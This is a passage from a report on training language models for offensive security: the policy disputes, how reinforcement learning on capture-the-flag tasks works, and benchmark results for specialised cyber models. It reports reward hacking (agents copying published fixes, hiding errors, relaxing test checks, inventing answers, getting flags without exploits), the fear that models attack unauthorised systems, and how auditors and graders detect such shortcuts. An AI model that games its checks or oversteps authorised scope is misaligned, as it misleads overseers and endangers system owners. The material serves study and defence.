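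Saxe credits another security researcher, Chris Rohlf, with convincing him of the basic argument. An academic paper, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, supports parts of it. The paper observes that regulation cannot bind criminals and that rules in one country push work into others. It calls for public funding of locally trained models, so that other countries need not depend on the United States or China. It also asks for research exemptions from any export controls, citing the trouble after the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states, extended its controls to hacking tools in 2013. But it values local models partly because their owners could control the training data and set their own rules for deployment. That would give more owners control, and some might choose to restrict their models.

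*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also doubts that restrictions achieve much, though it concedes that they delay particular attacks on particular products. One objection is that they also hold back the typical attacker, who lacks the expertise to build a good scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. The paper responds that offensive-AI policy is aimed at state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that scaffolds become easy to get once published. This response is convincing for those groups, but less so for a policy meant to stop large numbers of unskilled criminals.

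The best objection to wide availability comes from the National Academies, which expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because repair is harder to speed up than attack. Having more defenders does not solve this, because the library's programmer protects one site, while one attacker can try the same exploit on thousands, including some whose owners have never heard of the flaw.

Saxe answers that defence can speed up. He wants the security community to focus on the dull problems that let attackers into most networks, such as outdated software, exposed administration pages and logins that need only a password. He told ChinaTalk that defenders had been fixing tens of thousands of vulnerabilities with AI's help, while attackers still relied mostly on social engineering and known bugs. He would also support locking down a model if the evidence justified it, and is looking for someone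 to run an organisation that would collect such evidence.

Like Saxe, the National Academies expect long-term security to depend less on restricting access than on making systems resilient. They think defenders' knowledge of their own infrastructure could eventually become an advantage that attackers find hard to match. They disagree with Saxe mainly about how dangerous the years before then will be.

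### Five disputed points of fact

Much of the disagreement among Zhuo and colleagues, Saxe, and the advocates of restraint is about five factual questions. People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

1. Does training on offensive tasks work? Zhuo and colleagues need it to add a good deal to what a model learns from general training. So do advocates of restraint, since otherwise giving it up would achieve little. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggested in April 2026 that offensive skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes. Saxe expects states to retrain open-weight models for attack, so he too assumes that specialised training adds something.

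2. Can a model have strong defensive skill without strong offensive skill? Defence-first training makes sense only if it can, at least to a large extent. Zhuo and colleagues need it too, at least for the repair agents they would release to the public. Saxe would hand out both skills together, so separation matters least to him.

3. Who gains more, attackers or defenders? Saxe thinks defenders are already gaining more, while Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to, unless defenders prepare. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that the balance is not predetermined. It varies from tool to tool, and decisions about research and deployment can change it. A well-maintained browser and a neglected library website may therefore have different answers.

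4. How do models behave after this training? A closed range and a complete log are enough only if the agent cannot escape or mislead the people watching it. Advocates of restraint fear that a model with both offensive skill and a habit of reward hacking would attack systems that nobody authorised it to touch. Saxe thinks known precautions would have contained the models of mid-2026, but does not expect the same precautions to be enough a year later.

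5. Can anyone limit access to the skill? Zhuo and colleagues expect criminals to get it eventually, but their plan needs the limits to hold long enough for defenders to make repairs, and so does Anthropic's division between public and vetted users. Saxe thinks that trying to stop the spread is a losing battle. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees, and infers from a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that they no longer think it possible either.

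## How reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks of rising difficulty works

Whether training on offensive tasks works depends partly on how often the model succeeds. The model has no success to learn from if it never captures a flag, and it has nothing more to learn from a task once it always captures the flag. To avoid both problems, developers can use a difficulty ramp, also called a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and moves to harder ones as the model improves.

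### The training loop

Each attempt at a task, or run, takes place in an isolated practice system, which keeps the agent away from real computers. Resetting the system before each run stops changes made in one run from affecting the next. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 challenges from a public university archive into isolated practice systems.

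The agent gets a limited number of actions, ranging in published work from a handful of tool calls to a few dozen turns. The limit saves computing time when an agent is stuck, but it rules out solutions that take more steps.

A program then checks the flag. Some CTF-Dojo challenges have a fixed flag. Others create a new one when the practice system starts, so the model can't reuse a flag it remembers from its training data. The training procedure then compares several runs of the same task and adjusts the model's parameters.

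Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, apply this loop to penetration testing. The record of a run contains both the agent's commands and the practice system's replies, but they train the model only on the text the agent wrote. Otherwise, training would also push the model towards writing the system's replies.

CTF-Dojo has practice systems and automatic checks, but the models it trains do not learn from their own attempts. Zhuo and colleagues had two existing models attempt the challenges, kept 486 of the runs that captured a flag, and trained other models to imitate those runs. They did not use failed runs for training.

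### Why a flag makes a good reward

Open-ended security work has no check as simple as a flag. *AgentLSD* (2026) notes that success there may depend on how the findings are written up or how much a partial finding is worth. A CTF challenge can be run any number of times with the same check. This matters in training because runs can be compared fairly only if they are all checked the same way.

A CTF task can be graded by comparing two strings, but grading is harder without a flag. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese electronics company's models, describes security tasks in which the agent receives a project with a known vulnerability and has to produce an input that triggers it. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the input triggered the known vulnerability. One existing check runs the input on the program before and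 after the patch, but it rejects correct answers if the patch was incomplete. Language models used as judges give different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi instead compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original fault report.

However, this simplicity makes the tasks less realistic. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that a typical CTF task gives the agent a single undefended target that is guaranteed to have a vulnerability. An agent that trains only on such tasks gets no practice at working out which of many systems is vulnerable or coping with defenders who respond.

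### Learning from a group of runs

Most of the systems described here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task, whereas some older methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go.

Suppose the model makes *G* runs and run *i* earns reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a correct flag and 0 otherwise. The advantage of that run is

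*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that run more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If 2 runs out of 8 succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success therefore scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure scores about −0.58, so the eight scores sum to zero.

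| Successes in 8 runs | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large advantage, but the group contains few such runs. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove how these effects combine. For rewards of 0 or 1, the update from one task equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between what the successful runs have in common and what the failed runs have in common. The multiplier is therefore largest when half the runs succeed, and there is no update when all the runs succeed or all fail.

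Dividing by the standard deviation also puts more weight on tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. For a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises such problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved performance on the hardest tasks, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, stalled on them. This suggests that the extra weight can help when the aim is to learn hard tasks.

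The method does not identify which action in a run earned the reward. If an agent on the library site types nine useless commands and then one that finds the missing check, all ten become more likely. Useless commands also appear in failed runs, which make them less likely, so the problem partly corrects itself over many groups of runs. Even so, a useless habit that happens to accompany success can persist.

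### The arithmetic of difficulty

Let *p* be the chance that the model solves a task in one run. The variance of the reward is then *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the variance is zero only for tasks the model always or never solves.

The model learns nothing from a group of *G* runs if they all succeed or all fail. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*<sup>*G*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>, where the first term is the chance that all succeed and the second is the chance that all fail. For groups of 8, the chances are as follows:

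| Chance of success in one run | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 66% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define medium difficulty as a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, a range in which at least 83% of groups provide a training signal.

A ramp of rising difficulty is meant to keep tasks in the useful middle range as the model improves. Suppose a model solves the library task once in a hundred runs. It would learn from only about 8 of every 100 groups of 8 runs. If practice on simpler pages first raised its success rate to one in five, it would learn from about 83. Once its success rate reached 95%, it would learn nothing from about two thirds of the groups and would need a harder page.

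Larger groups are a poor substitute for raising difficulty gradually. At a success rate of 1%, doubling the group from 8 runs to 16 lowers the share of groups wasted because every run fails only from 92% to 85%. This waste is a particular problem in security training because successful attacks are rare and resetting the target for every run takes substantial resources, as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* notes.

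This arithmetic is a good reason to choose tasks of medium difficulty, but it does not show that raising the difficulty over time works. That also depends on whether skill at easy tasks carries over to harder ones, which only experiments can establish. A developer could also pick suitable tasks at every stage without putting them in a fixed order.

### How published work sets difficulty

One way to control difficulty is to generate the tasks. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote a program that produces 50 types of cryptography puzzles with random keys and flags. They sorted the types into easy, medium and hard, which would suit training on gradually harder tasks, but they trained only on the easy puzzles because early experiments with harder ones had gone badly.

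They did test another kind of ramp, which reduced hints rather than making the puzzles harder. One model got hints only for roughly the first half of training, another got them throughout, and a third got none.

| Training | New puzzles solved at least once in 8 tries | New puzzles solved at least 5 times in 8 | Outside CTF tasks solved at least once in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, then none | 90% | 14% | 18% |
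| Hints throughout | 90% | 14% | 18% |
| No hints | 88% | 24% | 8% |

Gradually withdrawing hints made little difference to how many new puzzles the model could solve at all, and the model trained without hints was more consistent. On the outside tasks, both models trained with hints did better, but they tied, so the benefit seems to come from the hints and not from withdrawing them. The model whose hints were withdrawn was clearly ahead only on a multiple-choice cryptography test, where it scored 19% and the other two scored 4% and 3%. Only one run of each kind was reported, so even that difference could be partly luck. Muzsai and colleagues conclude that it is better to leave hints out.

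Developers can also filter tasks during training. Xiaomi discards groups in which every run passes or every run fails. This filter adjusts automatically as the model improves, because a task that becomes too easy produces more such groups. The drawback is that the discarded runs have already used compute. CTF-Dojo has a related rule that keeps at most two successful runs per challenge, so that easy challenges do not dominate the training data.

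Other researchers change the form of training as the model improves. Kong and colleagues first trained a model on more than 500 expert walkthroughs, which record how people broke into practice systems, and then moved it to live CTF practice. On 33 penetration-testing tasks, a model trained with either stage alone solved three, while the model trained with both solved eight. This is evidence for combining the stages, but the model trained with both also had more training in total, and the researchers did not vary the difficulty of the tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) combines staged training with generated practice systems. It trains a small model to gain administrator privileges from an ordinary user account, first on recorded runs and then by reinforcement learning.

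Neither Muzsai and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues compared training on tasks in easy-to-hard order with training in random order. Muzsai and colleagues say that their generated puzzles support training with a curriculum, but this is still an assumption for a curriculum based on difficulty levels. The direct comparisons of the two orders come from work on mathematics and logic.

The most sceptical of these is *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, by Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026). They trained several models on arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, and gave every ordering the same amount of training. Easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smallest Llama model solved 4% of problems at the hardest training level before training and 94% afterwards, with either order.

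That result seems odd, since at 4% most groups of 8 would be wasted. A likely explanation is that the random order included easy problems from the start, so the model could learn from those and begin to solve the hard ones as it improved. If so, the training set needs easy tasks, but they don't all have to come first.

Other work is more favourable to raising difficulty over time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that gradually sampling fewer easy problems improves results on hard ones. According to the paper, a fixed order can make a model forget earlier tasks or overfit to easy ones. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) finds that whether easy to hard or hard to easy works better depends on the model, the task and how difficulty is measured.

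Mordig and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models or messier problems, and that raising difficulty gradually might speed up learning without changing the model's final performance. Speed would matter more in security than in arithmetic, because each run requires more resources. A security task may also have no easy version that exercises the same skill. The evidence therefore strongly supports training on CTF tasks that the model can sometimes solve, but gives little support for ordering them strictly from easy to hard.

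### Sparse rewards and faulty challenges

When almost no run captures the flag, designers often add smaller rewards for progress. Muzsai and colleagues rewarded correctly formatted answers, valid tool calls and code that ran without errors, which together were worth almost as much as the flag. On harder puzzles, the model captured the flag so rarely that it began collecting only the small rewards and stopped pursuing solutions. The researchers therefore dropped those puzzles from training. Even on easy puzzles, the model at first often wrote working code and then made up an answer without running it, so they added penalties for invented output.

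Kong and colleagues also give small rewards for commands that work. *Mastermind* (2026) instead gives graded credit for milestones towards reproducing a known vulnerability. It should be harder for a model to earn this credit without making progress than to do so with rewards for well-formed commands, but someone has to define the milestones for each kind of task, so the method loses some of the flag's simplicity.

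Another remedy for sparse reward is to give the agent hints. Zhuo and colleagues gave agents in CTF-Dojo published solutions with the flags removed, which raised success rates by up to 64% in relative terms. They then deleted the hints from the recorded runs so that models trained on those runs would not learn to expect hints.

CTF-Dojo reports four broken challenges in the original archive, where people had recorded the fixed flags by hand. If a stored flag is wrong, every honest run fails, and under GRPO this only wastes computation. A check that accepts wrong answers, or rejects only some of the right ones, does more damage because it reinforces the wrong behaviour.

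Xiaomi looks for such errors in its programming tasks by having an agent attempt each task four times. A second agent, the auditor, works out what a correct solution requires, judges the four attempts and compares its verdicts with the rewards. The tests may be too loose if the auditor rejects a solution that passed, or too strict if it accepts one that failed. Because the auditor can also be wrong, a disagreement only marks the task for review.

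### Flags without exploits

An agent can recover a correct flag without carrying out an exploit. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 CTF challenges. The records showed a working exploit for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

Agents obtained some of the remaining flags without cheating. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked it out there in 115 of these cases and had recalled it from memory in only nine. In other cases, the flag came from the practice system, but the language-model judges found no exploit. Security researchers who rechecked a sample mostly agreed with the judges.

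Milner and colleagues studied finished models, but their criticism applies to training too. CTF-Dojo verifies a run by its flag, so nobody examines how the agent found the flag before the run becomes training data. Its builders did search a sample of runs for text copied from the hints, which protects against leaks through the hints but not against flags left exposed in a challenge.

Shortcuts of this kind are hard to detect with simple checks. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that examined the command that revealed the flag. It marked 28% of the runs with a real exploit and 29% of the unsupported runs as suspicious, so it could not distinguish between them. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a way of reading an exposed flag in another, so telling them apart requires the whole sequence of actions.

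### Copied solutions in MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's report gives unusually concrete examples of reward hacking, though they come from ordinary programming tasks rather than security ones. In each task, the agent received an old version of a public software project and a description of a bug, and automatic tests checked whether its fix worked. But the project's maintainers had already published their own fix.

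In a task on pytest, a testing tool, the agent installed a newer release and read the repaired code. For Matplotlib, which draws charts, it downloaded the latest source. For Django, a framework for building websites, it looked up the history of the original repair. The agent stated these plans openly in its written reasoning. For pytest, it proposed checking whether there was "a more recent fix".

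Looking up an existing fix during training rewards a model for searching instead of repairing, though a programmer at work would often be right to do it. Searching doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed. CTF tasks have the same weakness, because players publish their solutions after contests. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which web search raised an agent's CTF score from about 13% to 24%, and several of the flags came from public solutions.

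Xiaomi tried to stop the copying before reinforcement learning began. It trained the model on corrected versions of the model's earlier hacks, in which the model identifies the mistake and returns to the task. It also removed leftover files that gave away solutions, cut off access to outside networks and told the agent not to retrieve existing fixes.

Xiaomi then had a separate "hack agent" search for remaining shortcuts, and it found many that had never come up in training. After each round of cleaning, Xiaomi ran another search, which often found more, and continued until the hack agent could no longer succeed in any of the environments.

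Because a model can discover new shortcuts as it learns, Xiaomi kept auditing the records of runs throughout training. In many of the programming tasks, a grading model also compared the runs in each group. If it confirmed that a run had relied on a leaked answer, it set that run's reward to zero before the group's mean was calculated. Suppose one of the 2 successes in the earlier example of 8 runs was copied. Under the standard GRPO formula, its advantage would fall from +1.73 to −0.38, making copying less likely instead of more likely, while the other success's advantage would rise to +2.65.

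Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of runs throughout the final training. Each update drew on about 25,000 runs, so even a 1% rate would mean about 250 hacks per update. The figure also excludes hacks that the grader missed, which were still rewarded.

Comparing training with and without the grader provides some evidence that the grader changed what models learned. Models trained without it increasingly used workarounds to pass tests, such as hiding errors and relaxing checks, while those trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise repairs.

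## What training on offensive tasks has achieved

Training a model on practice attacks helps defenders only if the skill carries over to real software. A model trained on the library's loans page may have learned only to find the same mistake in other copies of that page. It would be more useful if it could also solve an unfamiliar contest puzzle, and far more useful if it could find an unknown flaw in a browser. The studies that describe their training in most detail mainly test models on puzzles, while the best results on real software come from companies that disclose much less about their training.

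### Small models on practice tasks

Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their generated cryptography puzzles. On new puzzles of the same types, the model solved 35% at least once in eight tries before training and 88% after training without hints.

The paper gives inconsistent starting points. Its results table lists a gain of 78 percentage points, which implies that the model began at 10%. But 10% is the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, while the paper describes the scores after training as results on the easy ones. The 78-point gain therefore seems to compare scores on tests of different difficulty, and the rise from 35% is probably the fairer measure.

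The paper's comparison with larger models has the same problem. It places the trained models ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and slightly behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but GPT-4.1 and o3 were tested on the full set of puzzles. When o3 could run code, it solved 92% of the full set in at least one of eight tries. So a general model that had never trained on these puzzles did at least as well as the small specialist model, even though its test was harder.

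The small model learned, in part, how to use its tools. The share of its code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, and the share of answers in the required format doubled to nearly 80%. Most of that improvement came early in training. The share of attempts that solved the puzzle rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%, and kept rising throughout training, so the model was probably learning more than how to write working code and format its answers.

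Muzsai and colleagues ran an outside test on 120 tasks from picoCTF, a student contest that also covers web pages and program analysis. The model trained without hints gained only one percentage point, while the models trained with hints rose to 18%. The paper gives their starting score as 10% in the text but about 7% in the table.

Those low scores may partly reflect the files that come with 95 of the 120 tasks, which the agent could not process efficiently. If it solved none of those tasks, it could score at most 21%, and a model at 18% had solved most of the other 25. The skill did carry over to tasks that other people had written, at least for the models trained with hints. It is less clear why the third model hardly improved, and the reason could be chance, since there was only one training run of each kind.

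The gain on the multiple-choice cryptography test, where the best model scored 19%, is less convincing. Each question offers four to eight answers. If only one is right, eight random guesses will include it at least once on about two thirds of the questions, even when there are eight options. All the models did much worse than that, so the best one's lead probably has more to do with giving answers in a form the grader accepted than with knowing cryptography.

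Kong and colleagues tested their model, Pentest-R1, on penetration tests, which are closer to real work. It solved eight of 33 tasks after both stages of training, compared with three after either stage alone. This looks promising, but the numbers are small. By a simple statistical test that treats the results as independent, two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in five. The small model in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* also learned from recorded runs before it learned from reward, so its final skill reflects both methods.

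### Imitation of recorded attacks

The models in CTF-Dojo learned by copying other models' successful runs, although the work is sometimes grouped with these studies. They improved by up to 11.6 percentage points on three collections of CTF tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper by several of the same researchers, used no practice systems. The researchers collected contest players' published solutions and used language models to write the commands and replies that might have led to each one. Models trained on these simulated records improved by up to 13.1 points on the same three collections.

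Both results show that a model can learn to attack from records of attacks, even when a language model invented part of the record. Neither project rewarded a model for its own attempts, so the results are not evidence about reinforcement learning. This matters because a model that learns from reward can discover methods nobody has recorded, while imitation mainly teaches those already in the records. All three collections consist of CTF tasks, so the gains do not show what the models could do with ordinary software.

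### Known flaws in real projects

Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on tasks involving flaws in real software. The tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source programs and has found tens of thousands of flaws that people have confirmed. These tasks made up only 4% of the models' reinforcement learning. Programming made up 68%, and the rest included visual design and using everyday office tools.

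Both MiMo-V2.6 models, the large Pro and the smaller Flash, improved steadily on Xiaomi's own cyber benchmark during training. This is good evidence that the training mixture as a whole worked, but the security tasks may have contributed little to the improvement. To make a large program crash in a particular place, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why it behaves as it does. A model practises the same skills when it repairs ordinary bugs, and the mixture had about 17 times as many programming tasks as security tasks. Measuring the effect of the security tasks, which made up 4% of the mixture, would require a second training run without them.

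The same project provides some evidence that skill gained through reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar scaffolds. Xiaomi trained a model on programming tasks with four scaffolds, then tested it with three others. Its average score with those three rose from about 50% to 66%. This is encouraging for security agents, which also have to work with whatever tools their users have, but Xiaomi tested the model only on programming tasks.

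Xiaomi measures its models on four public security tests as well as its own, and OpenAI has used the same four. They set the agent different tasks:

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in a real software project |
| SEC-bench Pro | Reproduce a complex vulnerability from a bug report |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice |
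| ExploitBench | Develop a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit, with credit for each stage |

Xiaomi's training tasks closely resemble CyberGym's, except that Xiaomi gives its agents the compiled program during training and CyberGym does not. ExploitGym and ExploitBench differ more from the training tasks, because causing a crash is only the first part of writing an exploit. A gain on those two would be better evidence that the skill transfers to other tasks. Xiaomi also corrected the CyberGym tasks it considered faulty, so its CyberGym scores are not directly comparable with those of other companies.

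### Three reasons for a higher score

OpenAI's recent models for security work include GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. A model of this kind can outscore another for at least three reasons. It may have more skill, it may refuse fewer of the tasks, or OpenAI may have built it on a better general model. An example with invented figures shows how easily these get mixed up:

| Invented model | Tasks attempted out of 100 | Success rate when it tries | Score |
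|---|---|---|---|
| Old general model | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Old cyber model | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| New general model | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| New general model, trained only to refuse less | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| New cyber model | 100 | 65% | 65 |

A company that compared its new cyber model with its old one would announce a gain of 20 points, all of it from the better general model, since security training adds the same 5 points of skill in both generations. If the company compared the new cyber model with the new general one, it would find a gain of 17 points, but 12 of them would come from fewer refusals. Separating the effect of fewer refusals from that of added skill requires the model in the fourth row, which companies have little commercial reason to build.

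Refusals can make a model much less useful for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often several models carried out sensitive security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which GPT-5.6-Cyber is based, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the permissions that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. A penetration tester who needs such help every day would find GPT-5.6-Cyber far more useful than Sol even if it were no more skilled.

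### Where GPT-5.6-Cyber did better and worse

OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6-Cyber are especially informative because they include tests on which the specialised model lost to the general one.

It beat Sol on ExploitGym. It also did better on an internal test in which the model searches the current version of an open-source project for unknown flaws, shows how much damage they could do, and writes up the findings. OpenAI graded the severity of the flaws and how accurately the model judged that severity, and credits the better result to the specialised training.

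Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a second internal test, which also asks the model to find vulnerabilities and write a report. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The library's programmer would notice the missing detail, because she has to use the tester's description to repair the flaw.

Sol also scored higher than the specialised model on ExploitBench when each model had up to 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because more of the browser's protections stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. The specialised model's advantage in writing exploits therefore did not carry over to a harder test of the same general skill.

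Sol had refused nearly all the sensitive requests in OpenAI's other test, yet on ExploitBench it beat a model that accepted almost everything. It must have accepted most of the ExploitBench tasks. A model's refusal rate on one set of requests is thus a poor guide to how much refusals lower its score on another test, and only the records of the individual runs could show that effect.

GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason for longer than Sol. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, so GPT-5.6-Cyber used more computation. Some of its advantage on ExploitGym may have come from working longer on each task, and a user of Sol could partly match that by letting it run for longer.

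OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some of the specialised tasks it was directly trained for, but not enough to reach the Critical level, and both models stayed at High.

OpenAI used the specialised model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that could be combined, and Google repaired the reported vulnerability. OpenAI also reports at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database, and more than 400 flaws in the core of another operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges. The technical head of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model solved problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks. These findings show that a model with specialised training can be useful outside practice systems, but not how much the training contributed, because OpenAI does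 not say what Sol would have found in the same software.

### ExploitGym scores from different launches

The ExploitGym scores that OpenAI has published over the year are not directly comparable, because the test changed. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives GPT-5.5-Cyber's score as 39.5%. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the score it published for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November was 32.1%. A better model would not normally score seven points lower on the same test.

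A footnote to the August results gives the likely explanation. OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a new internal version, which it ran in more tightly isolated systems with strict monitoring for misbehaviour. Old scores can be compared with each other, and so can new ones if the test hasn't changed since August, but old scores should not be compared with new ones.

The table below compares cyber models only with general models of the same generation. It leaves out the GPT-5.6 generation, for which OpenAI's August announcement describes the test results in words.

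| Test | General model | Cyber model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 points |
| ExploitGym, old version | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.6 points |
| ExploitGym, new version | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 points |
| Finding web flaws without source code | GPT-6 Astra: 32.0% | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 points |

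The cyber model is ahead in every row. For GPT-5.5, its lead was smallest on triggering a known flaw and largest on turning one into an exploit. This pattern could be explained by training that taught exploitation in particular, or by the general model refusing more often when a task asked for a working exploit.

The last row comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), which describes Astra as the standard model without specialised security training. OpenAI published both scores at the same launch, so both models probably took the same test. The task is realistic, because outside testers often have to examine a website without seeing its code. The library's tester could read the page's code and spot the missing check, while an agent in this test would have to infer from the site's behaviour that the check was missing. If OpenAI ran Astra with its normal refusals,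 though, some of the 8.3-point difference would come from Astra refusing tasks rather than from weaker skills.

Astra's ExploitGym score, reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, dates from its launch in September, two months before GPT-6 Cyber launched. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit development with the permissions it gives vetted defenders, so refusals should account for less of the score difference here. If the test did not change between the two launches, security training added about six points.

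The improvement in general models raised scores more than the specialised training did. Astra scored 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though only GPT-5.6-Cyber had the specialised training. GPT-5.6-Cyber had itself beaten Sol, so Astra's lead over Sol must have been larger still. OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Cyber emphasised a 51% relative gain over GPT-5.6-Cyber, but on these figures most of that gain came with the new general model.

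### The contribution of better general models

The same launch included results on Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same scaffold, wrote working exploits for 166.

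But this comparison is between a new specialised model and an old general one, so it can't separate the effects of the three causes. It is like comparing the first and last rows of the invented table. A fairer measure of specialised training would be the number of exploits that Astra wrote for the same flaws.

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, and it showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. Earlier AI models had already searched Firefox, so these were not just easy flaws that nobody had looked for. Mozilla began issuing fixes soon after receiving the reports. This evidence of skill on real software is hard to dismiss, but like the V8 findings, it lacks a count for Astra.

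Results from outside testers suggest that Astra would have done well. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with Sol's 34. Both are general models. The challenges come from FrontierCyber, which Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes as a test on real systems that keep their normal defences. Irregular does not plant vulnerabilities in them or tell the models where to look. It designed the test this way because many older evaluations rely on documented flaws and public solutions. Astra took three sets of tests and improved most over Sol on this one, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

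The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even clearer difference between models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder practice networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those general models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the difference.

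These two results are the best evidence that offensive skill on realistic targets can rise sharply from one general model to the next. They also avoid a weakness of ordinary CTF tasks, which guarantee that the target has a flaw.

Any model can also score higher on a test if it has already seen the material. noze reports that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Familiarity with the older vulnerabilities may explain part of the drop, though the newer ones may also have been harder. A model trained specifically on exploits has more opportunity to see such material, so testing on new vulnerabilities is a fairer way to compare it with a general model.

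### The added value and risk of specialised training

Specialised training appears to make frontier general models moderately more skilled. The gains in the current generation are about six to eight points, and the GPT-5.6 results show that they can come with losses elsewhere. In both recent generations, OpenAI gave the cyber model the same risk rating as the general model it came from. Much of the practical benefit to defenders comes from the model not refusing the work and from its training to stay within the authorised scope.

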